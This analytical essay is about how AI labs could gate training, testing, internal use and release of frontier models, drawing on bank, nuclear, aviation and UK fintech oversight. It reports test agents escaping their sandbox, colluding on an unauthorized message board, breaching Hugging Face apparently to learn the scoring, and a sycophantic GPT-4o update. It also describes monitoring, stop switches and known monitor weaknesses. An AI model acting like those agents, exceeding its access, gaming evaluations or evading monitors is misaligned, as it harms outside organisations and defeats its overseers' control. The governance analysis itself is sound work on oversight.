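Before a bank sells a new kind of product, such as a mortgage with an unusual repayment schedule, its risk, legal, compliance and finance staff must each approve it. Banks call this new product approval and do it just before the first sale. That is early enough for a mortgage, because a loan can do no harm until the bank pays out the money. A release gate at an AI lab works the same way. Testers examine the finished model, a committee reads the results, and someone decides whether customers may have it.

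A model may do harm before it is released. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that in the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems during testing. A committee that met only before releases would have had no occasion to stop these tests.

The harm a model can do depends on its abilities, what it can access, and the safeguards around it. Release lets many more people use a model, but connecting it to a company's code or the internet also gives it more access. A lab therefore needs to decide whether to proceed each time it plans to give a model substantially more ability or access, and the decision to release comes last.

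### The attack on Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. On August 26 OpenAI published a technical report, alongside investigations by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

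The victim announced the intrusion four days before the developer worked out that it was responsible. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) partly explains this. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every run that used tools.

OpenAI's written thresholds did not help much either. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model with "High" capability, but needs them during development only for a "Critical" one. OpenAI first rated a model Critical on September 1, according to its *Path to Astra*. So in July no model had triggered the requirement for safeguards during development, although some could already break into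 another company.

OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since OpenAI ran the replay itself and already knew what it was looking for.

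A better test came on September 20, when a research model in training gained limited internet access. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

METR's investigation concentrated on the agents' behavior and reasoning, while the rules OpenAI described in August are more informative about who may stop a run. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, much as the 72-hour limit does at a reactor with a broken generator. The weak point is that the research team helps to judge an alarm that could pause its own work, so only the safety or security team should be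 able to clear it.

Stopping a run also requires a working switch. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November. Each research job has an identification number, and the servers running the model check with Control Room that the job may continue. The model stops producing output for a job within 35 seconds of someone ordering a stop. If Control Room fails, every job stops. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so an alert, a decision and a stop could together take about an hour. Monitors and people account for nearly all of that time, so a faster switch would hardly help. An hour would have been soon enough in July, but it might not be if an agent were copying the model's weights.

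Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood, each sent a researcher into OpenAI from July 21 to August 11 to examine its AI monitoring system. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. They studied the system as it stood by July 21, so their findings don't show how well the expanded version works.

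### From the first training run to release

Before training begins, reviewers have no model to test and can check only the plan, which includes the amount of compute, the protection for the model's weights, the tools the model will use, and how much stronger than its predecessor it is likely to be. Anthropic made a decision at this stage when it moved the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January. Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the delay on November 30. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work and building computing systems that protect weights better.

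The concern during training is that the model could escape. This risk is greatest in reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, often with software tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and continually has its strongest models try to escape. Reviewers can also test saved copies of the model during training instead of waiting for the finished one.

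Tests of dangerous abilities need their own approval, because a test of hacking ability gives the model hacking tools and a target. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs before announcing on July 30 that its models had hacked three organizations, in tests going back to April. According to its post of August 31, it then halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. While tests are halted, the company learns less about its models. A less disruptive precaution would be to have someone who didn't build the test environment confirm, before each series of tests, that nothing inside it can reach the outside. This check should also cover tests run by contractors, because Meta's incident occurred in a test run by an outside company.

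Internal use is easy to overlook because it has no launch date. Employees start using the new model for their work, and it may gain access to the company's messages, code and infrastructure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, covers external deployment and only some risks of internal deployment. In practice, OpenAI now goes further by monitoring all internal deployments that use tools and requiring a model to pass a safety review before employees can use it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also describes a review before internal deployment.

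Amodei plans to experiment with a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a newly trained model to develop the next one, and has proposed a law that would make the wait 60 to 90 days. At Anthropic's summer pace of one new model every four weeks, a 14-day wait would keep researchers from using the newest model about half the time. With the longer wait, they would always be two to four releases behind. That would slow research considerably, as Amodei intends, and give reviewers time to finish their tests before the model helped build its successor.

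At release, reviewers can test how outside users might misuse the model and whether its filters hold. OpenAI's decision in September to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that a check at this stage can work. Researchers at the company had raised concerns, and the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. But a model that exceeds its authority also endangers the company that made it, so a lab that shelves a release for that reason should decide at the same time whether its own employees may keep using the model.

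### Three companies, three procedures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of July 8, 2026) relies on public Risk Reports, published every three to six months, that cover every model in public use and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated AI research. If Anthropic determines between reports that it is using such an internal model, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The attack on Hugging Face took three days, so a report due within 30 days is useful for accountability but can't serve as a gate.

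The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, jointly decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The officer also approves relevant development and deployment decisions. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two, and who could then overrule the chief executive depends on the company's legal form. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must both approve Anthropic's case for going ahead if it relies heavily on the argument that the company's models add little to the risk rivals already create. The extra scrutiny is sensible because a company under commercial pressure will be tempted to use this argument.

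OpenAI's arrangements are spread over several documents, including its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which the company said in August 2026 that it would revise. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and management decides. The newer procedures divide a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI says only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by a board committee, whereas a bank's credit policy would specify which loans must go to a committee.

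Google DeepMind tests its models for early signs that they are approaching a dangerous capability. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the response plan goes to corporate bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). Version 3 of the company's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, extended safety case reviews from public launches to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

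| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | Officer approves relevant development decisions | No live internet; approved safety case for research jobs that use agents | Early-warning tests |
| Before internal use | Internal review; public analysis may follow within 30 days | Safety review | Safety case review for large-scale use of models that could accelerate AI research |
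| Before release | Public analysis if the model is significantly more capable | Safety review, with stronger safeguards from High capability up | Safety case review once a model reaches a critical capability level |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Company councils |

OpenAI's procedures now start earliest in training, probably because it has had the most publicized failure there. Anthropic has the clearest published rules for who signs off and what outsiders can read afterward. Someone designing these checks could combine the two approaches.

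### When an approval expires

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which had been on the market for almost a year. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad decisions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Some expert testers had felt that its behavior was slightly off, but the company released it because its quantitative tests and a trial with users looked good. The update was not a new model and crossed no capability threshold, so a rule that required a release review only for new models would not have covered it.

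Anthropic's experience shows why it is hard to schedule checks by the calendar instead. Its first policy required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute (raw compute adjusted for better algorithms) or after three months of other improvements. In 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval to six months because, the company said, the shorter one had made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing (Anthropic, 2026).

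The present version of Anthropic's policy relies on judgment. The company publishes a separate analysis when a model it releases is "significantly more capable" than all models whose relevant risks it has publicly analyzed. Comparing new models with those already analyzed helps catch a series of small improvements. Suppose a lab reviews a model only if its score on a hacking test is at least 10% higher than before, and five updates each raise the score by 8%. If the lab compares each version with the previous one, it reviews none of them, although the score ends up 47% higher. If it compares them with the last version it reviewed, it has to review the second update, which is about 17% better. Anthropic's policy puts no number on "significantly", so the company could still interpret the word in its own favor.

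The Preparedness Framework also treats changes in how people can use a model as a reason to reassess it. If OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model, or publishes its weights, the earlier safety reports may no longer apply. New evidence can also reopen an assessment. After July, any approval that assumed a test environment could contain the agents was no longer justified, even for models that had not changed.

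A workable rule would require a lab to reopen an approval when the model's abilities rise by a set margin over the last reviewed version, when the model gets new tools or a wider group of users, when someone weakens a safeguard, or when an incident contradicts the original argument for approval. Engineers can enforce much of this automatically, because new access requires a permission change, which the system can block until a reviewer signs off. Changes in the model's abilities or behavioral tendencies are harder to catch because someone has to run the right test.

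### Safety cases as a condition of training

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed on September 28 that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documents would cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaved. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

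*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop (including training and fine-tuning) as well as to deploy. But most researchers' sketches of safety cases began with a finished model, as Feakins and colleagues complained. OpenAI's proposal addresses that objection, and the word "continuing" makes it stricter than a single approval at the start. A model gains ability throughout a training run, so a safety argument that held in the first week may fail in the sixth. Reviewers could use saved copies of the model to decide at intervals whether to renew the approval.

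Control Room helps enforce the requirement, because every research job that uses agents must be linked to an approved safety case and the system can cut the job off. A safety case for the July test would have had to claim, with evidence, that the agents could not reach outside systems. OpenAI produced evidence of this kind in September, when teams of its agents tried to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data compression tool, and the company fixed them before resuming training on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A search that finds real flaws is better evidence of effort than one that finds none, but it can't rule out that a stronger model will find another.

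A lab that runs thousands of research jobs can't write a new safety case for each, so one case will cover many similar jobs. Researchers will be tempted to attach a new job to the nearest existing case even if it doesn't fit. To prevent this, each case should list the permitted model version, tools and network access, and the system should refuse any job outside those limits.

### What waiting costs

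Many people in the industry doubt that there is time for these checks. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, though one tester recalled having six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that development may outpace its ability to evaluate its models. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

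The METR and Redwood pilot shows how long an outside review can take. Two researchers spent three weeks inside OpenAI, and the public summary came out ten weeks after they left. At one release every four weeks, a lab would have launched about three models between the start of the review and the summary. But the researchers were studying the monitoring system, which stays in use from one model to the next. Once or twice a year, reviewers can thoroughly check containment, monitoring and the power to stop a run, and then spend the short time before each release on what is new in the model.

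OpenAI's two best-documented pauses were fairly short. After the July attack, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. The September pause, which also covered evaluations of its most capable models, lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Together the two pauses lasted 25 days, or about 7% of a year.

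Monitoring's ongoing use of compute may matter more. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference (running the model) being monitored. If half the compute in a ten-week training run goes to inference and the company adds no chips, monitoring would extend the run by about a week.

Anthropic's delay is longer, at six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called this "substantial" because American developers usually stay within a few months of one another and seldom lead their Chinese rivals by more than six months to a year. Six weeks would use up about half of a three-month lead, a quarter of a six-month lead or an eighth of a one-year lead. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused general releases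 of new advanced models, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays". Shareholders did not seem alarmed, since the stock rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but one day's price also reflects other news, and the company had been public for less than two weeks.

The competitive argument for proceeding is about safety as well as profit. Anthropic warns in its policy that if careful companies stop while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It has therefore replaced an earlier pledge to pause with narrower commitments. Anthropic promises to delay highly capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match them, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors who will soon match them have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. OpenAI's framework likewise allows it to relax some requirements if a rival releases a high-risk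 system without comparable safeguards.

The argument is persuasive only if the company that keeps going is safer than the rivals it fears. That became harder to claim in 2026, when four leading developers disclosed break-ins by their own models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. A company also can't easily know how careful its rivals are, and it has an interest in assuming the worst.

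OpenAI says that it paused despite the competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI now wants shared standards that would require each company to prove its safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set limit. The limits would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which has the advantage that developers can calculate it during training. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between labs and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

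Competition is a poor reason to skip the checks on containment and monitoring, which take only days or weeks and protect outsiders whatever other labs do. It is a better reason to avoid long delays before pretraining, because a company gives up part of its lead without knowing how much safety it gains. Anthropic has said that it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, so the company itself will judge whether that progress is enough.

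## What independent risk staff cost and where to find them

The people who carry out these checks must understand the model well enough to argue with those who built it. Few people do, and most of them already work on making models stronger or safer. This shortage is the main argument against giving an AI lab a second line.

A lab that moves 30 of its 200 safety researchers into review gives up 15% of its safety research, perhaps including the project that would have produced a better filter. The reviewers also need explanations from the people who trained the model. If each reviewer needs four hours a week, that comes to 120 hours, or only three full-time jobs, but the questions fall on the few people who can answer them, often just before a release. Because the reviewers no longer train models, their knowledge goes out of date. In time they may approve things they don't understand and hold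 up things they should have approved, while the board believes the models are being checked properly.

The people who build a system can understand its dangers and still fail to stop it. On a conference call the night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, the engineers who knew most about its booster rockets advised against launching in cold weather. Managers at their company, Morton Thiokol, overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. The Rogers Commission's investigation found that nobody had invited a safety representative to the call. At NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, the head of safety and quality reported to the director responsible for developing the hardware. The people on the call had the expertise they needed, though an independent safety officer might have given way too.

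Much of the work also requires less specialized knowledge than the objection implies. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three levels. Audits of a model's own behavior need scarce AI safety specialists, interfere most with releases and go out of date fastest. Audits of the systems around the model, such as access controls and monitoring, can use ordinary IT and security skills. Audits of governance, such as whether the right people approved a release, cost the least and stay valid longest. The July attack on Hugging Face was largely a failure of containment and monitoring, which belong to the second level. A security auditor from a bank could have asked about both, but would probably not have found a previously unknown software flaw.

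### What large banks spend

American bank supervisors expect banks to have adequate risk staff but don't set a ratio, so the best figures come from the banks. JPMorgan said in its shareholder letter for 2015 that the number of people working on controls had risen from 24,000 in 2011 to 43,000, and annual spending on controls from $6 billion to about $9 billion. The bank had roughly 235,000 employees and $59 billion in operating expenses that year, so controls accounted for about 18% of its staff and 15% of its operating expenses. Citigroup's chief financial officer said in July 2014 that almost 30,000 people would be working on regulation and compliance by the end of the year, or about 12% of the bank's staff.

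These figures are old, and each bank decided for itself what to count. JPMorgan's total probably includes many first-line employees, and neither bank reported risk, compliance and audit staff separately. Some of the growth also came from correcting past failures. In 2013 JPMorgan paid about $920 million in penalties over its 2012 trading loss, and it was hiring control staff while regulators pressed it to fix several other problems. A lab that built its second line earlier might need fewer people.

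Banks also employ thousands of people to check customers and payments for signs of money laundering, and an AI lab has much less of this work. So we shouldn't expect a lab to put 18% of its staff into controls. But banks show that a profitable company can keep a control staff of that size for years.

### Twelve frameworks scored

Outsiders can see little of how AI companies staff this work, but they can read the companies' published commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The researchers, who work at SaferAI, based their 65 weighted criteria on its proposed risk management framework. They scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion, giving low marks for wording such as "may consider". One researcher did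 the initial scoring of the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores.

The median score for risk governance was 20%, and scores ranged from 7% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 49% for Anthropic. None of the twelve companies described a central risk function that coordinates all its AI risk management. Nvidia came closest, with half marks for having "teams tasked with risk management" whose roles it did not explain. Eight companies scored zero on having an executive risk officer, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer, but Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether that officer makes risk decisions (the first line) or challenges them (the second line).

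Companies did much better on rules for deciding whether to develop or release a model, where ten of the twelve scored at least 50%. So most of them had written down how they would decide but not who would challenge the decision. This ought to be easy to improve, because companies can copy a risk committee from one another, or from a bank, more easily than they can copy a reliable estimate of the danger from a model. A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written on each point would score 75% on governance, but only 39% if it did the same for risk analysis.

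The scores measure companies' documents, not their conduct. Google DeepMind scored 12% on governance, though its parent, Alphabet, has an internal audit department, so some low scores may reflect only a short document. A company can also score well and break its promises. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that had the second-highest governance score. They published their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they favored G42.

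At about the same time, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published grades based on a wider range of evidence, including the companies' research and conduct. No company got better than a C+. SaferAI and the institute rank some companies differently (SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, and the institute puts it well behind), but both found the whole industry weak. SaferAI scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, and all the scores predate the White House Accord. The Accord's internal teams and board committees could raise several scores if the companies write down what those teams and committees are allowed to do.

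### A hundred people and a hundred million dollars

Here is a budget, purely as an illustration. A lab with 5,000 employees puts 2% of them, or 100 people, into independent risk roles. At $1 million each for pay, benefits and equipment, they cost $100 million a year. The lab might divide them like this:

| Role | People | Who needs to know frontier AI well |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing tests of dangerous abilities and safety cases | 25 | Nearly all |
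| Checking containment, monitoring and security | 20 | A few |
| Privacy, fraud and legal compliance | 30 | None |
| Tracking risks and incidents, reporting to the board | 10 | None |
| Internal audit | 15 | A few |

Anthropic is close to this size. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), it had $33.24 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The illustrative budget for nine months would be $75 million, or about 0.2% of that revenue. In the third quarter, Anthropic took in $100 million, a full year of that budget, roughly every 13 hours.

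Some researchers would cost more than $1 million, but even at $3 million each, the 100-person team would cost less than 1% of the $35 billion in revenue that thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports for the twelve months to September. Matching JPMorgan's 18% would take 900 people, who would cost $900 million at $1 million each, or about 2.6% of that revenue. The 100-person team would have added $25 million to Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss of $567 million. The largest labs can therefore afford independent risk staff, but a small lab has to spread similar costs over far fewer people.

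Experts are harder to hire. In this budget, about 30 of the 100 people need to understand frontier models well, and if all six companies that signed the Accord hired on the same scale, they would need about 180 such experts. The science is also immature. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and she called tests of several interacting agents "a mess."

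But the labs decide where much of the scarce expertise goes. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170%, or some 3,300 people, in the year to September. A company that can grow that fast can find 30 reviewers if it pays them as well as the people they review and gives them the power to halt projects. Ambitious researchers will avoid the job if they expect management to ignore their findings.

### Rotation and embedded reviewers

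A lab can find risk staff most quickly among its own researchers. A researcher could spend a year in the second line and then go back to building models. She would already know the tools and the people. After a few years, the lab would have dozens of researchers who knew what a reviewer looks for. Rotation also weakens the overhead argument, because no one leaves research permanently.

She is less independent at the start of the year, when she may have to review something she helped build, and toward the end, when she may be criticizing a manager who will soon decide on her promotion. Professional standards for internal auditors deal with the first problem by presuming that an auditor is not objective about any activity she was responsible for in the previous year. A lab that releases a model every four weeks would release thirteen in that time. A more practical rule would let her start immediately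 but keep her away from her old team's work and any project that team depends on. The second problem is harder, because even if the chief risk officer set her pay for the year and had a say in her next job, she would still have to work with the people she had reviewed.

A lab could also seat reviewers permanently with the teams that train models and have them report to the chief risk officer. The reviewers would hear about changes of plan in conversation instead of reading about them in a report. But people come to share the views of those they work beside, even when they report to someone else. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, reviewed the New York Fed's supervision of banks before the financial crisis and found its examiners too deferential to the banks, even though the examiners had legal authority and did not work for the banks.

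Aircraft certification comes closer to the position of a lab employee. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees certify parts of Boeing's designs on its behalf, while Boeing pays their salaries. After the two 737 MAX crashes, congressional investigators reported that about four in ten of these employees who answered a 2016 company survey said they had felt undue pressure. Reporting to the FAA as well evidently did not protect them from pressure at Boeing.

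The NRC limits how long a resident inspector may stay at one plant, partly to prevent this kind of familiarity. A lab could move its embedded reviewers to another team every year or two. It could also have someone outside the team check a sample of their approvals to see whether any reviewer had stopped raising objections.

### Outside evaluators in autumn 2026

Outside evaluators can serve several labs, so six companies don't each need to hire a specialist in, for example, how models deceive their testers. But these evaluators are small. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), so the illustrative lab's 30 experts would make up most of an organization that size. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests models on industry-specific work, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026.

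METR said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Vals AI raised $40 million in the same month. METR's commitments would pay about 70 people for a year at the budget's rate, so it probably lacks people and time more than money. METR writes in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that it has been hiring researchers from leading PhD programs, where the labs are surely recruiting too.

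The evaluators' largest projects are small compared with the companies they examine. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research to place assessors inside the company. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo is sending six people for four months. They will assess four claims, including that training gave the models no incentive to work against their developers and that the models have not tried to do so inside the company. That is six person-months for each claim, which seems short for questions that researchers have struggled with for years. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that critics also dispute whether the assessors will see enough.

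Some tests also need expensive materials. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026), one evaluator says that to responsibly test a model's ability to exploit unpublished software flaws, his team would have to buy information about such flaws. He says information about a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments bid against him. Buying information about twenty flaws could therefore cost as much as two of the illustrative lab's reviewers for a year.

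Public authorities are short of capacity too. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, says the EU's AI Office cannot properly enforce its safety standards. It lists grants of $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research for work on how models manipulate people, partly to help the office enforce the law. Together they total less than the budget allows for one reviewer. Founders Pledge was raising money for such work, so it had a reason to emphasize the shortage.

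An outside evaluator loses independence when it needs the client's goodwill. There are only a few frontier developers, so losing one as a customer would hurt. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor with an unfavorable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?" METR takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free computing tokens. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) also refuses their cash but accepts credits for using models from six AI companies, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Credits make an evaluator less dependent than salaries would, but a lab could still withdraw them.

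Anthropic pays directly for the staff whom Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is placing at Anthropic. It says it is paying directly because the work was urgent, and that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. ITPro reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work at OpenAI is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish its findings. Its role therefore sounds closer to advising the first line than auditing it.

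Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI, has suggested a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". Bank and nuclear supervision already work roughly this way. The OCC is funded by fees from the banks it examines, the NRC recovers most of its budget from its licensees, and neither lets a company choose its inspector. Good experimental evidence from the Indian state of Gujarat also supports the idea. Factories there used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors from a common pool, and had other teams repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory was within the limits, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from taking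 away the factories' choice. Auditors' work would also be harder to check at AI labs, because repeating a four-month study of a model is much harder than measuring a chimney's emissions again.

Governments may license evaluators, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. Licensing could keep out evaluators who lack the necessary skills, but it wouldn't stop a lab from picking the most lenient one. The six companies could remove that choice without a new law by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the evaluators. Because so few evaluators are available, assignments would also have to depend on who was free.

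Gomez and colleagues favor combining outside specialists with a permanent chief audit executive inside the company. The specialists would supply the technical skill, and the executive could limit the most sensitive material to a few people, which would suit a lab worried about leaks of its model weights. The executive should choose the specialists and report to the board, because otherwise the research managers could pick their own reviewers.

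### AI systems as reviewers

The cheapest extra reviewers are AI models, and the volume of material makes them hard to avoid. At one item a minute, a person would need about 29 working weeks to read the 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged before the attack on Hugging Face. The three outside researchers who investigated had six days on site and handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they judged to have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers" (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that these agents' output often left out key details, or was wrong or overconfident.

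That was one investigation in the summer of 2026, and newer models may do better. An AI reviewer can already be useful when a person can quickly confirm what it finds, such as a specific message in which one agent tells another how to get around a network barrier. A report that it found nothing important is much weaker evidence, because a person would have to read all 70,000 messages to confirm it.

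Independence is a separate problem that a better model doesn't solve. If a lab uses its own model as a reviewer, the people under review may have trained it, and may also control its instructions, decide which records it sees and choose when to replace it. Using another company's model would reduce this problem, but the lab would have to show its most confidential records to a competitor's system unless the competitor let it run the model on the lab's own computers.

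The second line should therefore own the AI reviewers it relies on, including their instructions and the logs they read. It can test them by planting known faults in the material they review. If a person hides 50 dangerous messages in a week's logs and the AI reviewer finds 40, its detection rate is roughly 80%, at least for messages like those. Someone outside the team that trained the reviewer should write the messages, with new ones for each test so that no one can train the reviewer to spot the old ones.

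## Adding controls as a company grows: the fintech banks

The largest labs can afford risk staff now, but a start-up may need them earlier, while it is still growing rapidly. The closest precedent is the fintech banks, software start-ups that obtained banking licenses and serve customers through a phone app. Supervisors have made several of them build an ordinary bank's controls after these banks had signed up millions of customers.

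### How Britain admits a new bank

A company that wants to take deposits in Britain needs a license from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial safety. Since 2013 the PRA has let applicants get one in two stages. In the first, authorization with restrictions, the company has enough certainty to raise capital and build its systems but can hold very few deposits. Revolut's limit was £50,000 in total, according to LBC's *Revolut launches UK bank after long-awaited all-clear from regulator*. This stage usually lasts no more than 12 months. Once the PRA is satisfied, it removes the restrictions and the bank can open to the public.

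Even then, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) doesn't expect a new bank to match an established one. The table lists the main steps on the path set out in its *Non-systemic UK banks* (2024).

| | On full permission | After about three years | After about five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent directors | At least two | At least three, including the chair | Usually a majority of the board |
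| Risk management | Policies written but untested | Fit for purpose, strongest on the largest risks | Mature controls covering every type of risk |
| Business | Untested, usually losing money | A credible plan to make a profit | Profitable, or a credible plan with capital committed to it |

The PRA adjusts these expectations to a bank's size and complexity and sets no fixed deadline. It tolerates weak controls at first because a young bank is small, and its orderly failure would do little or no harm to the financial system. But it has often seen "banks outgrowing their control environment", and it warns that adding controls late can cost more than adding them on time.

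### Monzo and Starling

Monzo received full permission in April 2017. Criminals use bank accounts to disguise where their money came from, so British law requires a bank to find out who its customers are and what they want an account for. In December 2017, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), the regulator warned Monzo that it was collecting too little of this information.

To let people join quickly, Monzo asked them few questions and relied on software to flag suspicious payments later. But the software could not tell whether a payment was unusual for a customer if Monzo did not know the customer's job or plans for the account. The staff who handled the alerts were often unsure too, and left 45% of alerts "undecided" in the first half of 2019.

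Early in 2019 Monzo also stopped checking new customers' addresses. About 20% of its existing customers had failed the check, and Monzo concluded that failure was not a reliable sign of criminality. But 47% of the customers it considered higher-risk had failed, so the check was informative, even though most people who failed it were probably honest. Without the check, Monzo accepted customers who gave their address as Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street or Monzo's own office.

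Monzo's internal reviewers saw much of this at the time. In reports from December 2018 and 2019, they said the bank needed to ask customers how they would use their accounts, and in one they called the omission a regulatory breach. Monzo still had not started asking by August 2020. The reviewers apparently had no way to make the bank fix the problem.

Starling's main failure was in checking customers against the British government's list of people under financial sanctions. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) found that since July 2017 an error in the system's settings had limited the check to people on the list with British citizenship or residence, who made up 39 of its 3,088 names. The system produced no alerts about individual customers for seven months from July 2022, and nobody noticed until the second line reviewed it in January 2023. At least one person on the list had opened an account.

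At the FCA's request, both banks applied for a restriction that barred them from opening accounts for high-risk customers while they repaired their controls, but each then opened tens of thousands of such accounts.

| | Monzo | Starling |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 590,000 in February 2018, 7.4 million in March 2023 | About 43,000 in 2017, 3.6 million in 2023 |
| Restriction | August 2020 to February 2025 | From September 2021, still in force in September 2024 |
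| Accounts opened in breach | 33,039, by June 2022 | 54,359, by September 2024 |
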